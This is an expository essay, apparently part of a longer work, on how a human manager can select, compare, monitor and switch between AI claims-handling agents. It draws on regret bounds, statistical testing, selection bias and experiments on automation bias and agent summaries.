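In January the manager doesn't know any of these figures. The usual measure of what her ignorance costs is *regret*: her total loss minus the total loss of whichever single agent turns out best over the whole period. Let an agent's loss for a day be the share of claims it gets wrong, so that it lies between 0 and 1. With k agents and T days, a simple method keeps her expected regret below √(T ln k / 2). It works like this:

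1. Give every agent a weight of 1. Each evening, multiply each agent's weight by e^(−η × its loss that day), where η is a small number that sets how fast she reacts.
2. Each morning, pick an agent at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Keep track of the logarithm of the total weight, which starts at ln k. Each day it falls by at least η times her expected loss, less a correction of η²/8. (The correction comes from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1.)
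4. The total weight can never be smaller than the best agent's own weight, whose logarithm is −η times that agent's total loss.
5. Putting the last two facts together, her expected total exceeds the best agent's by at most (ln k)/η + ηT/8. The choice η = √(8 ln k / T) makes this as small as possible and gives √(T ln k / 2).

The result comes from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for losses of any size. For three agents over a year, the formula limits regret to the equivalent of 14.2 days on which every claim goes wrong, or about 14,200 claims. That limit is too high to be useful, since A makes only 7,750 mistakes all year. If the manager knows that no agent ever gets more than 6% of a day's claims wrong, the limit falls to 6% of 14,200, or about 850 claims, a little over two a day. If she doesn't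 know in advance how long the company will keep the agents, the limit rises from 850 to about 1,200, using a bound proved in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010).

All this assumes that she learns every agent's loss every day. She could arrange that by having B and C process the same claims in the background while only A's decisions count. If she sees only the running agent's loss, the best possible guarantee grows with √(kT) instead, and if each switch also adds to her loss, the guarantee gets even worse. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains why with a case of two options whose losses drift over time. The chooser can learn which option is better only by switching between them often, and every switch adds to her loss.

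*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) derives the exact rate for this harder problem, which is a little below k^(1/3) × T^(2/3). It improves on earlier methods partly by giving extra weight to observations close to a switch. The manager can use this idea without doing the mathematics. A's last days and B's first days probably had similar weather, so comparing them is fairer than comparing A's January with B's July.

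### Guarantees that depend on the menu

Regret can be low even when service is terrible. If A, B and C each wrongly refuse 10% of all claims every day, the manager's regret is zero whichever she chooses, and 36,500 policyholders a year lose money they are owed.

More sophisticated results have the same limitation. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) studies a chooser who can change agents at every step. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. In the first of the model's two layers, a switching rule picks an agent based on the state and which agent had control last. In the second, that agent acts by its own fixed rules, and the world moves to a new state. The total penalty combines penalties for what happens in the world, for giving control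 to a particular agent, and for each switch.

Their algorithm starts with no information about how the agents behave or how the world responds. It estimates both over many separate episodes. Where the data are thin, it uses the most favourable estimate that still fits them, so that it tries options that have been tested little. They proved that total regret grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

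A driving simulation paired a machine driver trained on empty roads with a simulated human who was better in heavy traffic. After practice on 20,000 short drives, the algorithm assigned the quiet roads to the machine and the busy ones to the human. Either driver alone fell further behind the best switching rule at a steady rate.

So switching between agents can work better than using any one of them alone. But the theorem compares the algorithm only with the best switching rule for those particular drivers. If neither driver could handle fog, even the best rule would not prevent a crash in fog. The algorithm also had information about the road at every step and could change drivers mid-trip, whereas the insurance manager gets a summary in the evening. And every episode was independent, so a crash in one did not affect the next.

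Control engineers have studied a problem even closer to the insurance manager's. In Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, a supervising program can only switch among N prebuilt controllers for a machine whose dynamics it doesn't know, and some of the controllers would make the machine unstable. The program finds the right controller in a number of steps that grows like N log² N, without resetting the machine. A follow-up, Sun and Jadbabaie's *Finite-Time Analysis of Supervisory Switching Control via Graph-Structured Model Evaluation* (2026), shows how to judge several candidates from a single controller's run, which can shorten the search by up to a factor of N. These are strong results for a chooser that can only switch, but both proofs assume that the machine matches one of N known models and that the menu includes a good controller for it. The insurance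 manager has no proof that the same holds for her three agents.

Someone who can train an agent relies less on that assumption. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained a machine driver together with the rule for when it takes over from a human. In their simulations, this outperformed an extension of the earlier switching algorithm, which uses prebuilt machine drivers. A chooser gives up that gain because she can adjust the schedule but can't train the agents to suit it.

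### Asking for an acceptable agent

The manager could ask whether any agent meets a fixed standard instead of which agent is best. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) analyses this problem. The chooser must either name one option whose average result exceeds a known threshold or answer "None", and must be right with a probability fixed in advance.

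If the menu includes a good agent, the overseer can stop checking as soon as one clearly passes. To answer "None", she needs evidence against every agent, and the number of checks for each grows with one over the square of its distance from the threshold. An agent that misses the standard by half as much therefore takes about four times as many checks to reject. Recognising that three agents all narrowly fail takes many checks, and that effort is wasted if one of the three must run anyway.

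If she can also choose to run no agent, she can get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the menu. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) considers a chooser who has a familiar default and must keep her running total close to what the default would have achieved. In the office, the default is the claims staff. Suppose the company insists that the total number of correct decisions never fall below 95% of what the staff would have achieved. The simplest strategy is to build up a margin before experimenting. Each day of staff work adds 5% of a day's correct decisions to the margin, and a day with an untested agent that got everything wrong would use up 95%, so she needs 19 staff days for each day of experiment. If she knows that even a bad agent does half as well as the staff, nine days are enough. *Conservative Bandits* also describes a method that alternates between the default and the experiments more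 smoothly, with less regret than building up the margin first.

### A choice worth 1.6 bits

A choice among three equally likely agents carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A manager who chooses afresh every morning therefore supplies at most about 580 bits a year. If the running agent decides 1,000 claims a day and pays half of them, its decisions can carry 1,000 bits a day. If it refuses one claim in ten, they can still carry about 470. The manager's actual contribution is smaller than 1.6 bits a day because she won't pick at random. If she keeps A on 98 days in 100 and uses B and C for one day each, she supplies about 0.16 bits a day.

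She therefore can't fix faults one at a time. Suppose the policy has ten difficult clauses, and each agent has an 80% chance of reading each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that a particular agent reads all ten correctly is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that at least one of three agents does is about 29%. She would need 27 agents to choose from to be 95% sure that at least one was faultless, whereas someone who could instruct an agent would need ten sentences, one for each clause.

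However, bits measure how finely someone can control a system, and they don't measure how much harm she can prevent. A stop button carries at most one bit and can still be all the oversight a machine needs. A passenger who pulls a train's emergency brake has no say over the speed or the route, but she can stop the train. Giving the manager the option to run none of the agents only raises her choice from 1.6 bits to 2, but it may be the most valuable option she has.

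The reply holds when somebody notices in time that stopping is necessary and the stopped state is safe, as it usually is for a train but not for a claims office without staff. The choice among A, B and C carries at most 1.6 bits, and if all three treat storm claims identically, it carries no information about how to treat them.

### How many claims it takes to tell two agents apart

Suppose A wrongly refuses 2% of claims and B 1%. The manager wants a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding this one (the power). The standard approximation for the number of checked claims per agent is

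n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.02 − 0.01)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 2,300. If the auditor checks 50 claims a day, that takes 46 days for each agent, or about 139 days to try all three in turn. Running B and C in the background would bring it back to about 46 days in total, since one check of whether a claim was valid serves to mark all three agents.

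Smaller differences take far longer to detect. Telling 1.5% from 1% takes about 7,700 claims per agent, which is 155 days of checking. The manager may reasonably decide that half a percentage point isn't worth the wait, although it amounts to five wrongful refusals a day.

Faults that never show up in a test need a separate calculation. If an agent has a fault with rate p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 clean claims, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%. At 1,000 claims a day, a rate of 0.1% would still affect one policyholder a day on average. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the auditor would need 300,000 clean claims, which would take more than 16 years at 50 a day.

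The trials also have to resemble the work. If she tests in July, when perhaps one claim in 20 concerns a storm, 3,000 clean claims include only 150 storm claims. Her bound for storm claims is 2%, twenty times the 0.1% bound for claims overall.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the agent with the best test result introduces its own error. Suppose every agent on a menu wrongly refuses 2% of claims. In a test of 2,000 claims, each would make 40 mistakes on average, but the measured error rates would vary around 2% with a standard error of about 0.31 percentage points. The manager would then pick an agent whose measured rate was low only by chance.

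| Agents tested | How far the best one beats the average by luck | What its error rate appears to be (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard errors | About 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | About 1.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 standard errors | About 1.2% |

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) applies the same mathematics to trading strategies. Traders test a strategy by running it on past market data, which they call a *backtest*, and often judge it by its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of that return. For a strategy with no skill and a one-year record, the measured ratio behaves like a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The paper gives an approximation for the expected highest of N such draws, which is 1.57 for N = 10. Someone who tests ten worthless strategies on a year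 of data should therefore expect the best one to have a ratio of about 1.6, which looks excellent, even though its expected ratio on new data is zero.

A longer record makes the choice more reliable, because the part of a strategy's Sharpe ratio that is due to chance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of years. "Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism" uses this to derive a minimum backtest length. With two years of data, the best of seven independent, worthless strategies is expected to show a ratio of 1. With five years of data, it takes 45 strategies to reach the same ratio.

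*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates the effect with a program that generates random prices, tries tens of thousands of variants of a simple monthly trading rule on them, and then tests the best variant on a second set of random prices. Over 400 runs, the best variants' ratios centred on 0.9 for the first set and on zero for the second. In one example, the ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18.

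Bailey and colleagues show that in markets where high returns tend to be followed by low ones, the strategy with the best past results is likely to have some of the worst future results, and can do worse than zero. I see no obvious reason for claims agents to behave this way, so the insurance manager's chosen agent will probably do worse than its record suggests but not end up among the worst.

The number of attempts still matters to her, and she may not know it. She sees three agents, but if each vendor tried 100 versions on a public set of test claims and delivered the best, the winner came out of 300, and its expected margin from luck on that set is about 2.9 standard errors instead of 0.85. Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the risk without knowing the number of attempts. They add that setting some data aside for a final test doesn't solve the problem, since a determined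 analyst can keep trying until something passes both tests. She can avoid this by testing the chosen agent once more on claims that neither she nor the vendor has used before, and relying on that second result.

Worthless candidates are the worst case. When agents differ in quality, the one with the best score is on average better than the rest, but by less than the scores indicate. If the real differences among agents are about as large as the standard error of the test, roughly half of the winner's measured lead can be expected to be real. Choosing by test results is therefore worth doing with a large test and a varied set of agents, but is close to choosing at random with a small test and three near-identical agents.

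### When every agent has the same fault

Suppose each of the three agents has a 20% chance of misreading the storm clause. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three misread it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the agents always share the fault, perhaps because all three vendors built on the same underlying model, the chance is 20%. If the manager thinks the two cases are equally likely, her estimate should be their average, 10.4%.

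With ten independent agents, the chance that all of them have the fault is about one in ten million. But if there is an even chance that they share it, the figure stays at about 10%, however many agents the company buys. Even a one-in-twenty chance of full sharing more than doubles the figure for three agents, from 0.8% to 1.8%. The protection that choice offers therefore depends heavily on how far real models err together, which has to be measured.

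The manager usually discovers halfway through that A misreads the clause, and wants to know whether switching will help. If faults are independent, the chance that B and C both misread it too is only 4%. If the agents are equally likely to share faults or to have independent ones, it is 52%. If she then switches to B and finds the same fault, sharing becomes more likely, and the chance that C has it as well rises to about 87%. Trying C would then probably waste more time, so she should send the storm claims to her staff, if she has any.

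Shared faults are also the hardest to detect. Comparing the agents' decisions on the same claims is an easy way to find mistakes, since any disagreement means that at least one agent is wrong. But this comparison misses mistakes that all three make, such as refusing the same valid claim.

### The harm done before a switch

The damage from a fault that the manager does eventually correct is

harm = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to hand over)

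Suppose A wrongly refuses ten more people a day than B would, and she needs 46 days of checks to establish this, two days to decide and one to hand over. By the time B starts, A will have wrongly refused 490 more people than B would have. Almost all of the delay comes from the checks. Cutting the decision from two days to one would prevent ten of those refusals, while doubling the auditor's sample would prevent 230 by shortening the checks to 23 days.

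Small faults can do more damage than large ones before anyone corrects them. An agent that wrongly refuses 5% of claims instead of 1% makes 40 extra mistakes a day, but by the same formula as before, about 280 checked claims are enough to detect the fault. Checking that many takes under six days, during which the agent makes about 225 extra wrongful refusals, roughly half as many as the smaller fault causes before it is detected. This happens because the rate of harm grows in proportion to the difference between two agents, while the time needed to detect the difference shrinks with its square.

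Engineers have long known that switching among systems that are each stable can produce an unstable whole. *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems* (2017) notes that the right pattern of switching can also stabilise a set of unstable systems. In the office, suppose each agent takes two days to gather documents for a claim and starts again from nothing when it inherits another agent's file. A manager who switched agents daily would never finish a claim, even though any one of the agents would finish every claim if left alone. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the usual remedy for linear systems, which is a minimum wait between switches. If each system is stable by itself, some minimum wait always keeps the combination stable. Switching as fast as possible is therefore not the safest policy for the manager.

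Some of the 490 people can still get their money if the company reopens their claims. For others, such as a patient refused emergency surgery, the payment would come too late. If one in ten wrongful refusals causes permanent harm, 49 of the 490 people are permanently harmed.

The regret theorems are of little help when mistakes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all such guarantees assume a learner can recover from any mistake, which is why the algorithms can try everything. The paper gives the example of a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No method of choosing can guarantee a good result, because the learner can only find out which action is which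 by taking one, and that choice is permanent.

Their remedy is to let the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations before it acts. An earlier paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), proved that in general a learner that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Under further assumptions, mainly that the mentor's behavior can be learned, the learner can ask less and less often. An agent in the insurance office would ask for help by passing unfamiliar claims to experienced staff. That helps the manager only if some agent on the menu already does it and the company still employs somebody to ask.

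### Which faults each power can catch

The table assumes that an auditor reports to the manager and, in the last column, that competent staff are available to take over.

| Type of fault | Selection | Switching | Option to run none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault that another agent lacks (A misreads the storm clause) | Yes, if the test includes enough storm claims | Yes, after a delay | Yes, after a delay |
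| Small difference in error rates (2% against 1%) | Only with about 2,300 checked claims per agent | Only after weeks of checking | Only after a similar comparison with the staff |
| Rare fault (less than one claim in 1,000) | Rarely; even 3,000 clean claims only just rule out a rate of 0.1% | Only after it has done harm, and the next agent may have it too | Yes if she never starts the agents; otherwise only after it has done harm |
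| Lucky test result | No; picking the top score causes it, and a fresh test exposes it | Yes, if live results disappoint and another agent is better | Yes, if the staff do better |
| Fault that all the agents share | No | No | Yes, if somebody notices and the staff don't share it |
| Fault that appears when conditions change (a new rule after a flood) | No, unless the test anticipated the change | Yes, if another agent suits the new conditions | Yes |
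| One wrong decision by a generally good agent | No | No | No, except by withdrawing the agent from every claim |
| Fault in the handover itself | Avoids it, by keeping one agent | No; switching causes it | Partly; handing over to staff can go wrong too |
| Irreversible harm | Yes, if a test reveals the fault before work starts | Only for later claims | Yes if she declines all the agents at the start; otherwise only for later claims |

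## Experiments on whether people pick the better agent

The insurance manager needs about 2,300 checked claims per agent to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% one. A buyer without that much evidence might watch the agents at work, read a description of them, or try them on a few questions. Researchers have tested all three methods. People often pick the wrong agent when the examples are badly chosen and do much better with well-chosen ones, but their confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right.

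### Watching each agent separately

Most of these experiments use game-playing agents, because the score shows which agent is better. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) trained three agents on a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800. Forty online participants watched short videos of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

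Some videos showed the start of the agent's play, some showed random clips, and others showed highlights, the moments when the choice of move mattered most. A program found the highlights using the agent's *Q-values*, which are its estimates of how much reward each available move will eventually bring. At each moment, the program subtracted the lowest Q-value from the highest. The difference is large if, for example, one move wins points and another gets Pac-Man eaten. Each highlights video showed the five moments with the largest differences, with some of the play around each.

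Participants picked the better agent far more often with highlights than with opening footage, and somewhat more often with highlights than with random clips. Opening footage misled them most when they compared the agents trained on 200 and 2,000 games, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on. One participant wrote that it "made some risky turns" and expected it to lose first. Vendors also show opening footage when they start a demonstration of a claims agent with the morning's first claim.

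Participants were also more confident with highlights than with opening footage in two of the three comparisons. Yet when they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they were more accurate with highlights than with random clips but no more confident. Viewers may assume a short video is enough because they don't know what it left out.

Highlights also depend on the agent's own estimates. A poorly trained agent may rate a dangerous moment as ordinary, and the program then leaves it out of the video. If a claims agent treated a flooded house as routine, its highlights would probably not include that house.

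### Watching the moments where two agents differ

Two good agents may have the same important moments and make the same moves in them. Their highlight videos then look alike, even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore built a single video from the moments where two agents would act differently. Their program works like this:

1. It starts a simulated game in which one agent, the leader, makes the moves. At every step it also looks up the move that the other agent would make.
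2. When the two moves differ, it lets the other agent play on alone for five steps and records where that agent ends up.
3. It rewinds the game to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader until the next one. It does this for ten games.
4. It scores each disagreement. It first puts the two agents' Q-values on a common scale, by dividing each agent's values by the largest one. The value of a situation is the sum of both agents' ratings of it. The score is the difference between the value of the situation the leader reached after five steps and the value of the one the other agent reached.
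5. It shows the five disagreements with the highest scores, skipping near-duplicates, with both agents on the screen at once.

Suppose the leader's path ends in a situation that the agents rate at 0.9 and 0.7, and the other path ends in one they rate at 0.4 and 0.5. The ratings add up to 1.6 and 0.9, so the score is the difference, 0.7. If both paths lead to similar situations, as when two cars overtake a lorry on different sides, the score is close to zero. Amitai and Amir also considered scoring how strongly each agent favoured its own move at the moment of disagreement, but that would have given high scores to some disagreements that made no difference a few steps later.

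The researchers tested the method on Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and then a river. The expert agent averaged about 110,000 points. An agent with limited vision, which was worse at perceiving oncoming cars, averaged about 55,000, and a mid-range agent with half the expert's training averaged about 50,000. The researchers recruited 74 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them $3 each plus ten cents per correct answer, and split them at random into two groups. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents. One group saw a separate highlight video of each agent, and the other saw two disagreement videos for each pair, with each agent leading in one of them.

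The group that saw disagreements did better than the highlights group on every pair. The paper's effect size is a rank-biserial correlation, which equals the difference between the two groups' success rates when answers are either right or wrong. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the highlights group's rate was at most 100% minus that difference.

| Pair | Average scores | Lead of the disagreement group | Highest possible success rate with highlights |
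|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 percentage points | 51% |
| Expert and mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 percentage points | 51% |
| Limited vision and mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 percentage points | 76% |

With separate highlights, people picked out an agent that scored twice as much as its rival no more reliably than chance. A single unlucky clip out of five may have turned them against the expert, which was the best agent. One clip in the expert's video showed the frog hopping between logs, and a participant wrote in their explanation that the expert "seems very indecisive".

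Among participants who chose correctly, confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither group was significantly more satisfied with its videos. The people with the less useful videos apparently couldn't tell that their videos were less useful. This is a problem for the manager's epistemic access, because she can't use her confidence to judge whether she has seen enough.

(The third pair is weaker evidence than the other two. Each agent's score is an average of only ten games, so the "right" answer between 55,000 and 50,000 is itself a little doubtful.)

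Buyers often have to choose between agents with different priorities, where neither is simply better. The second experiment tested this case with 45 participants and simulated cars on a motorway. One agent earned rewards for driving fast while keeping its distance from the car ahead, another for staying far from all nearby cars, and a third for driving fast in the right-hand lane. Participants watched both kinds of video and said which agent in a pair showed more of a particular trait.

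Disagreement videos helped significantly in only one of the two pairs of agents, largely because the highlights for that pair happened to be misleading. They showed the agent that kept away from other cars only in the right-hand lane, so it looked like the agent that preferred that lane. In the other pair, the disagreement clips were misleading on one question. In those clips, the agent that kept its distance from the car ahead had an empty lane, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate. The researchers had also left out the pair with the most similar priorities, which would presumably have been the hardest to tell apart.

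### Whether a buyer could make such a comparison

The full method needs both agents' Q-values, agents that always make the same move in the same situation, and a simulator that can be rewound. The insurance manager is unlikely to have any of these, since her vendors sell finished products. If the agents run on language models, their output may also be partly random, so A could pay a claim on one run and refuse it on the next. She would then need to check how often A's decision on the same claim changes between runs before drawing conclusions from its disagreements with B.

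But finding disagreements is much easier than ranking them by Q-value. With only old records and a trial licence, the manager's company could run A and B on last year's 365,000 claims and list those they decide differently. If the agents disagreed on 3%, the list would have about 11,000 entries. The manager could rank them by the money at stake and ask an experienced claims handler to read the top fifty.

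Old records are enough here because a claim decision is a single step. If an agent writes to policyholders and acts on their replies, the company would also need a way to simulate those replies, because the records don't contain answers to the questions a new agent would ask.

### Reading about agents instead of watching them

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared written summaries of how agents behaved with highlight videos in a study of 192 online participants. A language model wrote each summary from captioned records of an agent's play. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One headed for its goal efficiently, one could see only the squares close to it, and one moved at random.

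Participants first watched two minutes of an agent's play and then rated a written summary and a highlight video of that agent. About 75% preferred the text. They were then given one kind of summary and had to match it to the right agent from three short videos. People did better than chance with both kinds, and the difference between text and video was not significant for any of the three agents. An earlier version of the study, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir's *SySLLM* (2025), reports odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39 for the three questions, so the differences were not all in the same direction. For the short-sighted agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the video, but not significantly more accurate.

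Text summaries can also include things that never happened. Researchers who had trained such agents checked the summaries point by point, giving half marks for partial matches, and the average score was 0.84. One summary claimed that the agent frequently looks for walls in its path, and every researcher who checked it rejected that claim. A manager reading the claim would have no reason to doubt it, whereas a video can mislead her only by leaving things out.

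Matching a description to an agent is also easier than choosing an agent to rely on. One of the three agents moved at random and never opened the door.

### Faults that a short clip would not show

The weaker agents in these studies had faults that affected their play throughout, such as poor vision or too little training. A claims agent's worst fault, by contrast, might affect only one claim in 200, and a random sample of five claims would include an affected one only about 2.5% of the time. Showing clips where the agents disagree improves those odds only if another agent handles the affected claims correctly.

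Mistakes in a game are also easy to recognise, because the frog gets run over, whereas a wrongful refusal looks just like a rightful one to anybody who doesn't know the policy and the evidence. If the insurance manager knows claims well and has time to read the files, she could be better at recognising mistakes than the paid participants, who had only just learned the rules of the game. She also has more at stake than ten cents an answer. None of the experiments tested experienced buyers, so it is hard to say how much these advantages would help.

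Participants also compared only two agents at a time and could not reject both. A person who can reliably tell that the expert agent is better than the mid-range one may still be unable to tell whether either is good enough to use.

### Guessing from a few answers

A manager who tries an agent on a few claims has to guess how it will handle the rest. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed 147 people what simple agents did in some situations and asked them to predict what the agents would do in others. In one task the agent moved around a grid, and in the other it chose drugs based on unfamiliar medical readings. People might work out the agent's goal and predict whatever would serve it, or they might find the most similar example and expect the same action. Lage and colleagues concluded that people reason differently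 in different settings, and that choosing examples to suit the reasoning people use can improve their predictions. Examples that work well for one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to another.

For language models, the larger problem is that people predict their performance badly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected almost 19,000 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised the estimate.

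For most randomly paired questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. They did when the questions seemed related, which is a sensible way to judge a person. But the model Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a piece of basic arithmetic wrong.

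A more capable model can give its user worse results. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can do only arithmetic with a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who has seen the stronger model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong, while a user who gives the weaker model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

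They then measured how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. The score ran from 0 to 1 and weighted wrong answers more heavily for more cautious users. For someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of a correct answer, a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models (0.57) for users who needed to be only 50% sure, but the lowest (0.379) for those who needed to be 99% sure. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 for the cautious users.

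That last gap is small. The expectations also came from a statistical model fitted to the participants' answers, so nobody in the study chose between GPT-4 and Alpaca. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer elementary mistakes. As a result, people could guess more accurately, or they could trust the models more and catch the remaining mistakes less often.

The insurance manager can't limit the harm from a wrong guess by giving A the easy claims and keeping the hard ones for her staff, because whichever agent she picks decides every claim. If she watches A handle a complicated liability claim and infers that it can surely read a storm clause, she relies on that inference for every storm claim that follows.

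### Choosing among language-model agents

An experiment on coding agents comes closer to the manager's choice. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) presents a system that replays a user's recorded session with a different agent. A language model plays the user, because the original messages may not fit what the new agent does. For example, a complaint about a premature change makes no sense if the new agent doesn't make that change. The model works from a list of what the user wanted, what prompted each request, and what would have satisfied it. The method needs only recordings and permission to run the agents, which a buyer could plausibly get.

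Sixteen users of coding agents each supplied one of their own sessions and predicted how they would rank three agents on it. They then read replays of up to three turns per agent, with the agents' names hidden, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

These numbers are close to what chance would produce. There are six ways to rank three agents, so if the second ranking were unrelated to the first, about 13 of the 16 users would have changed their ranking and about 11 their first choice. Either users could barely predict which agent they would prefer, or three turns were too few to produce a stable preference. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the later rankings were right, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

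The changes followed a pattern, which suggests they weren't all noise. Users ranked the smaller models higher than they had predicted, and 12 of the 16 concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session. Fourteen agreed that the replays would help them decide how to use coding agents, though the Frogger results are a reason not to rely on such ratings. The simulated users were also imperfect, as participants said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did, and 13% did not.

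In a separate test, Kim and colleagues replayed 58 recorded tasks with five models and scored each model on how much of the work it completed and how many messages the simulated user had to send. The best model depended on how people worked. On tasks where no request depended on something that came up along the way, GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fourth. On tasks where some requests did, the two swapped places. The exact order may not hold up, because the groups had only 35 and 23 tasks, with a single replay of each.

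The insurance manager never adds a request once her agent is running. A ranking based on the experience of people who steer their agents could therefore lead her to choose the wrong one. She would do better to test A, B and C the way she will have to use them, without intervening after the start.

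## Experiments on whether people notice when to switch

Suppose the insurance manager has picked the best of her three agents, and it starts refusing valid claims. She can replace it the same day, but only if she notices. Psychologists studied this kind of monitoring in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. They found that some people leave a failing system running, while others abandon a good one because they saw it make a mistake.

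*Automation bias*, the overreliance that Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions, means following an automated system instead of looking for and weighing other information. A closely related problem is *complacency*, which means checking a system too rarely because it usually works. They lead to *omission errors*, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and *commission errors*, in which someone acts on a wrong prompt from the system without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

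The manager makes an omission error if agent A wrongly refuses storm claims and she does nothing because the evening summary contains no warning. She makes a commission error if monitoring software recommends replacing A and she does so even though the auditor's figures show that A is fine.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiments on both errors in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map.

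Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
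| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid noticed 97% of the six events, and students with it noticed about 59%. (Skitka's text gives 65%, which doesn't fit her averages.) Both groups had the same gauges and joystick task, so workload can't explain the difference. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

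Yet the aid improved performance overall, so removing it would have been a mistake. Similarly, an AI agent that handles insurance claims might make fewer errors than the claims staff but make the remaining errors harder to spot, because people have stopped looking for them.

The students generally distrusted the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

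In a follow-up, Skitka tested 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Having a second person who could watch the gauges made no significant difference.

Professionals have the same problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots used to computerised cockpits fly airline-style scenarios, and making the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected warning signs that had never appeared. If a manager's memory works the same way, her account of why she kept an agent running is weak evidence of what she checked. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that also studied Patriot missile crews, concludes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that interfaces contribute to automation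 bias even among highly trained users.

### A recommended missile

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, with as many as 128 launched in a single strike. When a new target appeared, someone had to decide which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain considered how much of that decision to automate. Software could easily rule out missiles without enough fuel or the right warhead. It was harder to decide whether the software should also recommend one of the remaining missiles.

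Cummings and Guerlain tested this with 64 engineering students, who first had about 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz on reading the display. The students worked from printed sketches of the screen. One version showed only the data on each missile, and the other also marked suggested solutions. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and that the recommendations could cause automation bias. They kept automation of this decision to a minimum.

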